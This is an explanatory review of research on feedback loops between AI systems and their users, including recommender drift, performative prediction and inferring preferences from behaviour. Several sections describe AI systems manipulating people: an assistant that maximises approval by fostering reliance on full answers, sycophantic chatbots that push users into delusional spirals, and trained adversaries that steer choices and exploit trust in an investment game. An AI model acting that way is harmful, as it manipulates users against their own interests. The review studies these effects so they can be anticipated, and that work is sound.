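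Suppose the developers test each kind of reply once on new students, all with *x* = 0.1. They find 66% approval for hints and 63% for answers, so they forecast that the assistant will mostly give hints. If the assistant plans far ahead, this forecast is wrong about what it will do, how much approval it will get and what will happen to the students. The test measured both approval rates correctly, but it held *x* fixed. The developers would have to give the same student several answers in a row to notice the problem.

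One-step optimisation is not reliably safe either. Hints and answers are equally popular at *x* = 1/7 (about 0.14), and answers are more popular above that. A student who starts at 0.2 therefore gets full answers even from the one-step agent, and each one increases her reliance. For the student who starts at 0.1, a single full answer at the start, given by mistake or as an experiment, raises *x* to 0.19, and the one-step agent gives her answers from then on.

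The eight objectives lead to different policies for the student whose reliance starts at 0.1. The table assumes that the horizon is long (except for myopic reward), that her reliance would stay at 0.1 without the assistant, and that the assistant gets no approval for staying silent.

| Objective | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Gives answers |
| Final reward | Gives answers, even with a horizon of two exchanges |
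| Initial reward | Gives hints |
| Natural shifts reward | Gives hints |
| Constrained real-time reward | Stays silent, because any reply would change her reliance |
| Myopic reward | Gives hints, but gives answers to a student who starts above 1/7 |
| Privileged reward | Gives hints or answers, depending on whose judgement the developers choose |
| ParetoUD | May give any mixture of hints and answers, but must always reply |

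The ParetoUD result depends heavily on how satisfied the student would be if the assistant did nothing. If every version of the student would be 65% satisfied working alone, the rule permits only silence, because a student with no reliance would reject any policy that gives more answers than hints, and a fully reliant student would reject any policy that gives fewer than 1.4 times as many answers as hints. For a real assistant, "doing nothing" is hard to define, since the student might ask a friend, open a textbook or use another chatbot.

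### Recommenders that change what people like

Models of recommenders make more specific assumptions about how people change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models each user as having a level of interest in each item. In its main illustration, interest rises a little when the user clicks on an item and falls a little when they see it without clicking. Higher interest makes a click more likely, so each click makes further increases in interest more likely.

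They call an interest *strongly degenerate* if it moves ever further from where it started, towards plus or minus infinity. They prove that repeatedly showing an item leads to this with probability 1 under fairly mild conditions. Each change must have a limited size, and on average high interest must keep rising, and low interest keep falling, by at least some fixed amount. *Weak degeneracy* requires only that interest sometimes makes ever larger excursions from its starting point. This is much less worrying, because an interest that falls with every click, as boredom might make it, can satisfy the conditions for weak degeneracy while spending nearly all its time near the middle.

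In this model, the choice of recommender affects how fast a user's interests run away. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five items at each of 5,000 steps. With four of the five recommenders, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. Interests ran away most slowly when items were recommended at random. They ran away faster with a recommender that had perfect information about the user's current interests than with two standard algorithms that had to learn them. More accurate predictions of a user's current interests can therefore make those interests change faster. Jiang and colleagues propose continually adding new items, so that the recommender never needs to show any one of them indefinitely.

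The rule was not fitted to data from people, and the field studies cited with it conflict. An analysis of film ratings found that the films people were recommended and watched became less varied over time, but several studies of online news found evidence against this narrowing. A study of Facebook attributed echo chambers more to people's own choices than to the algorithm.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's tastes as a vector *p* of length 1 and each item as another, *q*. The person's liking for the item is the inner product *p*·*q*, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, *p* becomes *p* + *η*(*p*·*q*)*q*, rescaled to length 1, where *η* sets the size of the step. The person's tastes therefore move towards recommended items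 they like and away from those they dislike, a pattern known as *biased assimilation*.

If the recommender shows the same item every time, each showing divides 1/(*p*·*q*)² − 1 by (1 + *η*)². With *η* = 0.1, someone whose liking for an item starts at 0.2 reaches 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.96 after 30. The total shortfall from perfect liking, added up over all showings, stays below a fixed limit however long the recommender runs. The recommender needs very little information about the person, because almost any item they slightly like will become a favourite if it is shown often enough. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that the recommender has an accurate picture of its users. Across many users, tastes converge on the nearest available items, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

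They propose the alternative goal of keeping people's tastes where they started. A carefully weighted random mixture of items can achieve this, because items on different sides of a person's tastes pull in different directions. Always showing the item closest to those tastes does not, because they still drift towards it. Their guarantee requires a varied enough catalogue, a person who becomes less impressionable with time, and knowledge of the person's original tastes. It does not address whether anyone could infer those tastes from ratings.

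Dean and Morgenstern took their rule from a model of opinion polarisation, and they prove results about it but don't measure how people behave. They note that boredom has the opposite effect, since people tire of recommendations that are too similar. For the study assistant, which effect applies could determine whether a student who likes worked solutions wants more of them each week or gets fed up with them.

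*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 paper by researchers at Facebook, uses a similar rule and includes an experiment on a live video service. According to Facebook's summary, the researchers ranked borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen a lot of it. Exposure fell and overall engagement rose by 2%. The experiment tested the remedy, not the rule of drift. The result fits somewhat awkwardly with a simple version of the rule, which would predict that these users had come to like such videos and would miss them. They may have grown tired of the videos, or their viewing may never have reflected what they wanted.

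### People who do not yet know what they like

A student's choices may change while their needs stay the same, because the student is still finding out what those needs are. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem named after slot machines. Each machine, or *arm*, pays out at its own unknown rate, and the player has to balance trying new arms against using the best one found so far.

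In each round of the assistive version, a person requests an arm, a robot pulls that arm or another, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards. The study assistant is in a similar position if it can observe what kinds of help a student asks for but not how much she learns from each.

Helping is easy if the person already knows the best arm and only occasionally makes a mistake. The robot can pull whichever arm the person has requested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The same policy can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose a student tries practice problems one evening, does badly and returns to worked examples. The assistant treats her requests as a settled preference and offers only worked examples, so she never gets a second try at practice problems, which might have changed her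 mind. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and the robot can get stuck on the wrong arm forever when the person always chooses the arm that has given the best results so far.

A robot that takes the person's learning into account can avoid this trap. It tries every arm from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most. The pair eventually choose the best arm almost every time, provided the person requests the arm with the best average record more often than any other.

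The researchers also simulated games with four arms, 50 rounds and payouts of 0 or 1. One simulated person chose the best arm so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot trained on the correct model of this person raised the total payout by 2.13, while a robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five kinds of learner, this mistaken assumption led to lower payouts than no help. A robot that treated the person as a learner could also lower the payout if it assumed the wrong kind of learning. One trained for a learner that picks each arm in proportion to the chance that it is best lowered this person's total by 2.18.

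People who learn well are not necessarily the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss will never stop making mistakes without help. But the robot can infer from their requests exactly what reward each arm gave, so the pair can do as well as the best possible player.

This model assumes that people change by learning from payouts, while their underlying preferences stay the same. Chan and colleagues tested it only with programs as the learners and present their results as a proof of concept, though psychologists have used one of the programs' policies to model how people play such games. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) proposes a version in which the variation in each arm's payouts is directly observable, as a step towards more complicated models of people.

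### Rational users and agreeable chatbots

People's beliefs can run away even if they reason perfectly from what they hear. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
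2. The chatbot privately looks at two relevant facts.
3. The chatbot makes a claim about one of them.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how a rational person should revise a belief in the light of evidence.

With probability *π*, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whatever claim would most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, true or not. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.

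The user starts out giving each answer a 50% chance and believes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, so she multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of whichever answer a report supports. Once she has seen twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one, she is over 99% sure of the false answer. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

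The probability of a spiral is below 1% with an impartial chatbot and 50% with one that is always sycophantic, because then nothing the user hears depends on the truth and early opinions determine the outcome. In 10,000 simulated conversations at each sycophancy rate *π*, even a rate of 10% made spirals significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented claims at random also caused spirals, but fewer, because its errors did not depend on the user's last message and so did not reinforce what she already thought.

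Making the chatbot truthful reduces spirals but does not eliminate them. A user who is nearly certain of the false answer will state it almost every time. An impartial chatbot then gives her a fact that supports the false answer 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can give her such a fact whenever at least one of its two facts supports the false answer, which is 64% of the time. If more than about 42% of its replies are sycophantic, most of the true facts she hears will support the false answer. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading models, as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

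Warning the user also helps. In another set of simulations, the user knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its claims and estimated how sycophantic hers was as they talked. Spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. When the sycophantic chatbot used only true facts, spirals increased with the sycophancy rate and were more common than when it invented facts, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

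The evidence that such spirals happen comes from reported cases. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 that the Human Line Project has documented. They also describe two men who continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic. These cases show that the outcome is possible, but they don't show that people update their beliefs as the simulated user does. The rule-discovery experiment described earlier gives some support to one part of the mechanism, which is that confirming examples produce false confidence.

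Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. This seems too strong, because the simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot. A real student can check a textbook or do badly in a test, and she may also change her mind more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. On the other hand, the sycophancy rate stays fixed throughout each simulated conversation, whereas weekly retraining on ratings could raise the study assistant's rate.

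## How can the loop be modelled from people's responses alone?

A developer who doesn't trust any theory of how students change can still record what students do under each version of the assistant. The models below treat people as a black box. They assume that people's behaviour depends on which system the developers deploy, and usually that a small change to the system changes behaviour only slightly. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, contrasts this approach with models that start from people's utility functions, which describe what each person wants to achieve.

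### Predictions that change what they predict

If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, it may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. Their framework has three basic parts:

- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
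- *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of the data that people produce after the developers deploy model *θ*. The function *D* is the *distribution map*.
- *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the loss, which measures how badly model *θ* fits a data point *z*.

In *repeated retraining*, the developers deploy model *θ_t*, collect data from *D*(*θ_t*), and replace the model with the one that has the lowest average loss on those data. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three numbers:

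- The *sensitivity*, *ε*, limits how strongly people respond. If two models are a distance 1 apart, the distributions they cause are at most *ε* apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The *smoothness*, *β*, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as either the model or a data point changes.
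- The *strong convexity*, *γ*, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, so a high *γ* gives the loss a sharp minimum.

Suppose the developers change the model by 1. The data then move by at most *ε*, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most *εβ*. Because the loss curves upwards by at least *γ*, its minimum moves by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this number is below 1, which means *ε* < *γ*/*β*, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the models converge on a single stable point.

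Perdomo and colleagues also prove that this limit is tight, meaning that for any *ε* ≥ *γ*/*β* there is a case in which retraining never settles. Abrupt responses can also keep it from settling. In one of their examples, everyone's response is 1 if the model predicts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The retrained model then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

### An accurate prediction can hide a large change

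Suppose the study assistant predicts how many questions an average student will ask in an evening, and displays that many suggested questions. On average, students ask one question unprompted and *ε* more for each suggestion, so if the prediction is *θ*, the average response is 1 + *εθ*. Each week the developers retrain the assistant to predict the average just observed, using the squared error (*y* − *θ*)² as the loss, where *y* is the number of questions a student asks. For this loss *β* and *γ* are both 2, so retraining converges if *ε* is below 1.

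| Retrainings | Prediction, *ε* = 0.5 | Average response | Prediction, *ε* = 1.2 | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 3.64 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 1.999 | 25.96 | 32.15 |

The prediction settles at 2 when *ε* = 0.5 but grows without limit when *ε* = 1.2. Real students would run out of time in an evening long before they asked 32 questions, so the straight-line response must fail at some point, but the model provides no information about where.

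The case that converges is more worrying for a developer who relies on accuracy, because low error does not show that the system has left people unchanged. Before the loop began, students asked one question on average. At the stable point they ask two, as the assistant predicts, so the error has fallen from 1 at the start to zero even though students' behaviour has changed.

More detailed accuracy checks have the same weakness. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studies predictions that affect outcomes but not the recorded features of the people concerned. He proves that an algorithm can efficiently find predictions that remain *calibrated*, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, even when people's responses change abruptly as the prediction changes. Someone who saw only the predictions and outcomes might conclude that the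 system forecasts very well and has no influence on what happens.

Calibrated predictions can also have high error. Suppose, as an extreme case, that students pass an exam with exactly the probability the assistant announces. If it gives everyone a 50% chance, half of them pass, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish the students who pass from those who fail. Everyone would pass if it announced 100% instead, and it would make no errors. Perdomo proves that a calibrated predictor can have the highest error of all the available models when each model is judged on the outcomes it would produce.

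Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest such error *performatively optimal*. An adaptation of their coin-flipping example, with invented numbers, shows that this model need not be a stable point. Without the assistant's influence, one kind of student picks practice problems over worked examples 60% of the time, and another kind does so 40% of the time. The assistant predicts 50% plus *θ* for the first kind and 50% minus *θ* for the second, and these predictions raise the first kind's true rate by 0.2*θ* and lower the second's by the same amount. At the stable point, the assistant correctly predicts 62.5% and 37.5%. The optimal model predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, although the true rates are then 63.3% and 36.7%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because it moves the two kinds of student further apart, which makes their choices easier to predict.

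A developer who minimises prediction error over the whole loop thus has an incentive to make people more predictable, even if the developer has no interest in changing them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when *ε* is small and the loss is well behaved. But a developer must know much more to find an optimal model than a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, whereas checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

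### People who remember earlier versions

The distribution map represents people as responding to a model in the same way whichever models came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces it with a *transition map*, in which people's next responses depend on both the new model and their current behaviour. One of the paper's examples adds *εd* to the average response, making it 1 + *εd* + *εθ*, where *d* is the previous average. For the study assistant, *εd* could represent habit, with students asking more questions this week if they asked more last week.

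Retraining now converges only if *ε* is below 1/2. At *ε* = 0.5, where the version without memory settled at 2, the prediction rises by one question every week indefinitely. The general condition is *ε*(1 + *β*/*γ*) < 1, which is stricter than before because each change in people's behaviour affects their later behaviour both directly and through the retrained model.

Memory also makes short tests misleading. With *ε* = 0.4, students who see no suggestions settle at 1.67 questions an evening. If the assistant then shows one suggestion and the developers do not retrain it, the average rises by 0.40 in the first week and eventually by 0.67, so a one-week test measures only 60% of that version's full effect. If they retrain it weekly, the average climbs to 5.

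One answer is to keep each model in place until people's behaviour stops changing, and only then retrain. Brown and colleagues prove that this converges under conditions similar to those for ordinary retraining, though more slowly. They also simulated loan applicants using the credit records of 18,357 people. In each round, one copy of this population reacted to the newest lending model, a second copy to the previous one, and a third to the one before that. Unless people reacted very strongly, accuracy became high long before the models stopped changing. A developer who saw accuracy level off could wrongly conclude that the loop had settled.

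In one setting, the applicants who reacted first received about 2% more favourable decisions over the first ten rounds than those who reacted last. Students who hear late about a new version of the assistant might also gain or lose from the delay, and an average over all students would not show this.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows people's responses to depend on the entire history of deployed models. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. This definition judges each fixed model on data that people produced in response to the deployed models, not on the data they would have produced in response to that fixed model. For example, if students have come to rely on full answers, an assistant that gives hints may look bad on their data even if they would have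 done well with it from the start.

### Which side adapts faster?

A system retrained weekly changes faster than a student's study habits but more slowly than her choice of what to type next. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that how quickly the system and the people adapt, relative to each other, can determine where the loop ends up. The paper studies people who deliberately try to get a good result from a system, such as spammers writing emails to get past a filter.

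If the company updates its filter every few months and the spammers adapt within days, the spammers have time to find the best response to each filter. The company can anticipate this and choose a filter that works well after they have adapted, so it leads and they follow. If instead the company retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they can choose emails that will do well after the company has retrained the filter. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, when one side is fast enough relative to the other, simple learning rules on both sides converge to an outcome in which the slower side leads.

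Some ride-sharing drivers have logged off together, which made the pricing algorithm raise fares in response to an apparent shortage, and then logged back on. Students could similarly agree to give every hint a thumbs-down for a week to get full solutions after the next update.

In one standard problem, where people can alter their recorded features but not the true outcome, both the company and the people do better if the people lead. Faster retraining could therefore help both the developers and the students. It could also change the outcome of a loop that the developers had tested only with slower retraining.

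These results assume that people pursue a goal and learn how the system reacts. Most students do neither when they rate an answer, and one student's ratings hardly affect a model that learns from thousands of others. Habits that change slowly are not enough to let students lead the system. The theory fits organised groups better, and perhaps assistants that keep a separate memory for each user.

### When the system's answers become its training data

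A narrower kind of loop can arise when the only change in people's habits is that they reuse what the system produces. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) considers a model that learns from internet material, some of it produced by an earlier version of the model. Suppose two-thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of photographs are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. A model that always chooses the more likely label will label every new healthcare worker "nurse". If people then post as many new pictures with the model's labels as there were in the original set, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. If the model instead picks labels at random in the original proportions, the share stays at 67%.

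The face-classifying network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment amplified its bias in much the same way. Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this kind of amplification. Let *δ* be the largest gap between the bias in a model's answers and the bias in its training data, and let each round add *m* examples from people and *k* from the model. If *δ* does not grow as the data accumulate, the total amplification never exceeds *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*. The limit is 2*δ* when half of the new examples come from the model, and 10*δ* when nine in ten do.

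In experiments, gender bias grew rapidly when a model labelled people's roles in images, and a language model's output became more toxic and repetitive. The language model stayed much more stable when it chose words at random according to their probabilities than when it searched for the most likely text. But the guarantee depends on people continuing to supply new examples from an unchanging distribution. If the assistant also changes how students write, the examples counted in *m* are no longer free of its influence.

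### Testing a learned model of people

Instead of assuming how people respond, one can fit a neural network to records of their choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this and then tested whether a system that had learned to steer the network could also steer people. They worked in three stages:

1. They trained a *recurrent neural network*, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's next choices in a simple task.
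2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the *adversary*, to steer its choices.
3. They let the adversary interact with new people, whom they recruited online.

The first network was very small and had no built-in theory of reward, memory or trust. Dezfouli and colleagues gave its recurrent layer only ten units for one task, eight for another and three for the last.

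In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, each of which might or might not give a reward. The adversary had to make them prefer one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each over 100 trials. The researchers trained the first network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary "burned" the other square's rewards by assigning them when the person was unlikely to choose it. It gave the target square enough rewards early on to establish a preference, then rewarded it only occasionally to save some for later.

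The second task measured self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common ones and hold back for the rare ones, which made up 10%. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and received no information about how each person was doing. The 139 people who saw the shapes in the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, while people who saw them in random order made 9.5. Dezfouli and colleagues included only people with fewer than 32 errors, so this result applies to fairly careful participants.

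In the third task, people played ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary was trained to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. In games with 209 people, it earned significantly more than a player that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained with the same method to equalise the two players' earnings, left a significantly smaller gap in games with 155 other people.

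The tasks show that a model with no theory of why people choose as they do can be good enough to steer new people, at least on average and in a simple task. But the adversaries did worse with real people than in simulation. The first adversary achieved 76.4% in simulation, so the shift it caused in real people was about three-quarters of the predicted one. The adversaries in the investment game did slightly worse. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the tests may have differed from those in the training data.

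They also warn of *extrapolation error*. The adversary can push people into situations that were rare in the original data, where the network predicts poorly. Optimisation may make this worse, because an adversary searching for the most effective policy will favour any policy whose effect the network overestimates. A developer who trains the study assistant against a simulated student would face the same problem, whether the simulator is a small network or a language model.

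Training against the wrong learner weakened the adversary much more. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target square 73.4% of the time, but the rate was only 58.1% against the network trained on people. The adversary trained using the human data reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. An adversary's success against one kind of learner is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against another, even when both choose between the same two squares.

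These experiments measured choices within a single short session. They do not show that anyone's preferences changed afterwards, and the adversaries did not retrain on the people they interacted with. The tasks also offered very few actions, so data from a few hundred people covered them fairly well. No data set could cover a student's possible conversations with the study assistant that well.

### What a developer does not know before release

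All of these methods need data on how people respond to the system that will actually run, but before release a developer has response data only for earlier systems. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that someone who knew the distribution map well enough to simulate it could retrain as often as needed without involving real people. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume that the developer does not know the map.

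In the suggested-questions example, one deployment with *θ* = 0 gives an average response of 1, which fits every value of *ε*. A second deployment with *θ* = 1 would give 1.5, and the developer could then infer that *ε* is 0.5, provided that the average response is linear in *θ* and nothing else has changed. If the second deployment falls in an exam week that adds 0.2 questions, the developer will estimate *ε* as 0.7 and forecast a stable point of 3.33 instead of 2. Errors in *ε* change the forecast more as *ε* approaches 1, since the stable point is 10 for *ε* = 0.9 and 20 for *ε* = 0.95.

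Collecting more data from the old system does not remove this uncertainty. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) analyses a learner who knows only a range for each parameter of the distribution map. The bound on the learner's error contains a term proportional to the uncertainty about the map, and the paper proves that a learner cannot avoid this dependence when all the data come from before deployment.

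The framework also leaves out the option of deploying nothing. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework therefore doesn't define the effect of deployment itself. In the example, *θ* = 0 describes an assistant that makes no suggestions, and students with no assistant might behave differently from students who have that one.

Applying the convergence condition to a chatbot raises two further problems. Large neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so there is no *γ* to put into the formula. The distance between two sets of parameters is also a poor guide to what users notice, because very different parameters can produce the same answers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the second problem by making the distribution map depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters,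 but the developer must still find out how strongly people respond to those predictions.

Recent papers mostly choose *ε* instead of estimating it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops confidence regions for the stable point and tests them on simulated data with a known *ε*. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) does much the same, with 10,000 simulated samples and an average response of *εθ*, which again gives a threshold of 1. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses real data from the German public employment service. A prediction that someone will be unemployed for a long time makes the service more likely to offer them training, which may help them find work sooner. But the paper uses these data to illustrate its bounds on prediction error, not to estimate *ε*.

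Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) cites a field measurement of a related quantity, the performative power of online search, which concerns how far a search engine can influence what its users do. That measurement does not show how students would respond to successive versions of an assistant. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated *ε* for a chat assistant in use.

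Research on people and AI adapting to each other also lacks suitable data. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works, of which only seven dealt with adaptation on both sides and only eleven observed more than one episode of interaction. To estimate *ε* for the study assistant, its developers would have to give different versions to different groups of students and wait for the students' habits to settle. By then, some students would already have experienced the side effects that the estimate was supposed to predict.

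## Can a person's biases and preferences be read from behaviour?

Even if the developers of the study assistant measured how students respond to every version of it, they would know what students do but not why. One student asks for full solutions because she only wants to finish her homework. Another wants to learn, and asks for full solutions because she overestimates how much she learns from reading them. If both make the same requests and give the same ratings, the developers can't tell which kind of student is using the assistant. An update that gives everyone full solutions would suit the first student and harm the second, and the two might react differently to a bad exam result.

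A hidden quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine it. If two explanations give every possible data set the same probability, no amount of such data favours either of them. More tosses can show whether a coin is biased, but a million more homework sessions would not distinguish these two students. The developers would need another kind of data, or an assumption about what students are like.

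### Any preference fits any behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two hidden parts. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. The *planner* *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, *π* = *p*(*R*).

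They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. They add, from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever an agent then does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

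One might hope to reject the silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a student who keeps asking for full solutions, these explanations all turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and asks for solutions regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
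- She wants to avoid everything she does, and is perfectly irrational.

Any program that describes her wants and her planner can also compute her behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also takes only a few lines. For example, "she wants to learn and usually acts sensibly" becomes "she wants to stay ignorant and usually acts against her own wishes", which predicts exactly the same requests.

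The proof assumes a programming language in which those extra lines are few. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. For example, it would have to include that an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for something, and that this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support the conjecture with qualitative arguments but do not prove it. Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation would fail, because a preference can't be distinguished from its opposite that way.

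People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can deduce these assumptions from behaviour alone. A developer who makes them can safely reject the explanation that the student wants to stay ignorant. The theorem is therefore less of a practical obstacle than it sounds, though choosing between two plausible explanations is harder.

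### Two students with the same choices

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a pair using a multi-armed bandit, the slot-machine problem introduced earlier. Each arm succeeds at a fixed rate that the user does not know. The user chooses by *Thompson sampling*. For each arm, she draws a possible success rate at random according to her current beliefs, then picks the arm with the highest draw. After seeing the outcome, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She usually picks arms that have done well, but she still tries ones she is uncertain about. An observer sees her choices but not their outcomes.

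The user may misperceive outcomes. Under a *static bias*, she recognises a success with probability *u* and mistakes a failure for a success with probability *v*, whatever she believed before. She therefore sees an arm with true success rate *μ* succeed at the rate *uμ* + *v*(1 − *μ*).

Suppose the arms are two kinds of help from the study assistant. A student can do the next exercise alone 20% of the time after a full solution and 60% of the time after a hint. She always notices when she gets it right, but mistakes half of her failures for successes because she doesn't check her answers. Full solutions therefore seem to her to work 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time, and hints 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% of the time. Another student judges her results correctly, and her true rates are 60% and 80%.

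If both students start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. For any given choice, both perceive a success with the same probability, so their updated beliefs have the same distribution, and so do their next choice and all later ones. In the table, each student starts out thinking every success rate equally likely. The table also includes an unbiased student for whom the true rates are 20% and 60%.

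| | Biased, true rates 20% and 60% | Unbiased, true rates 60% and 80% | Unbiased, true rates 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions seem to work | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Hints seem to work | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Repeats a solution if she tried one first | 53% | 53% | 40% |
| Repeats a hint if she tried one first | 60% | 60% | 53% |

The bias does affect behaviour, as the last column shows. The developers can't detect it because they don't know the true success rates, and higher success rates would explain the same choices.

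Biechy and colleagues prove that for any user with a static bias, an unbiased user in some other world produces the same distribution of choices over any number of rounds. So no method that uses only the choices can have an error rate below 50% for both users. A developer who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a student is biased will still think so after a million choices. Ratings would not help either if students press thumbs-up whenever they think they have succeeded, because choices and perceived outcomes together also have the same distribution for both users.

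Both students in the example eventually ask almost entirely for hints, which are the better option for each of them. But the biased student believes that hints work 80% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Suppose the developers add automatically marked exercises, which work 70% of the time and which nobody can misjudge. Both students will still come to prefer hints. This is the right choice for the unbiased student, but the biased student would succeed 10 percentage points more often with the exercises. Some static biases even reverse a user's ranking of the options. Biechy and colleagues include a simulated user who recognises 30% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes, and who therefore comes to prefer the worst option.

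The theorem assumes that the two users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, that success rates stay fixed, and that the bias does not depend on what the user believes. It also assumes that the observer has no information about the true rates. If the developers knew that full solutions never work more than half the time, they could rule out the unbiased student with rates of 60% and 80%. The developers might also learn something from many students who face the same success rates. Biechy and colleagues leave that case open, but they note that a whole population of biased users can look like an unbiased one if the rates can vary freely from student to student.

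### Bias that grows with confidence

Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, is more complex than a static bias, and Biechy and colleagues model it separately. In their model, the user notices every success, but the higher her expectations of an arm, the less likely she is to notice its failures. If she expects it to succeed with probability *m*, she notices a failure with probability at most *C*(1 − *m*)^*p*, where *p* is above 1. In their main simulation of this bias, *C* was 1 and *p* was 2, so a user who expected success half the time noticed 25% of failures, and one who expected it 90% of the time noticed 1%.

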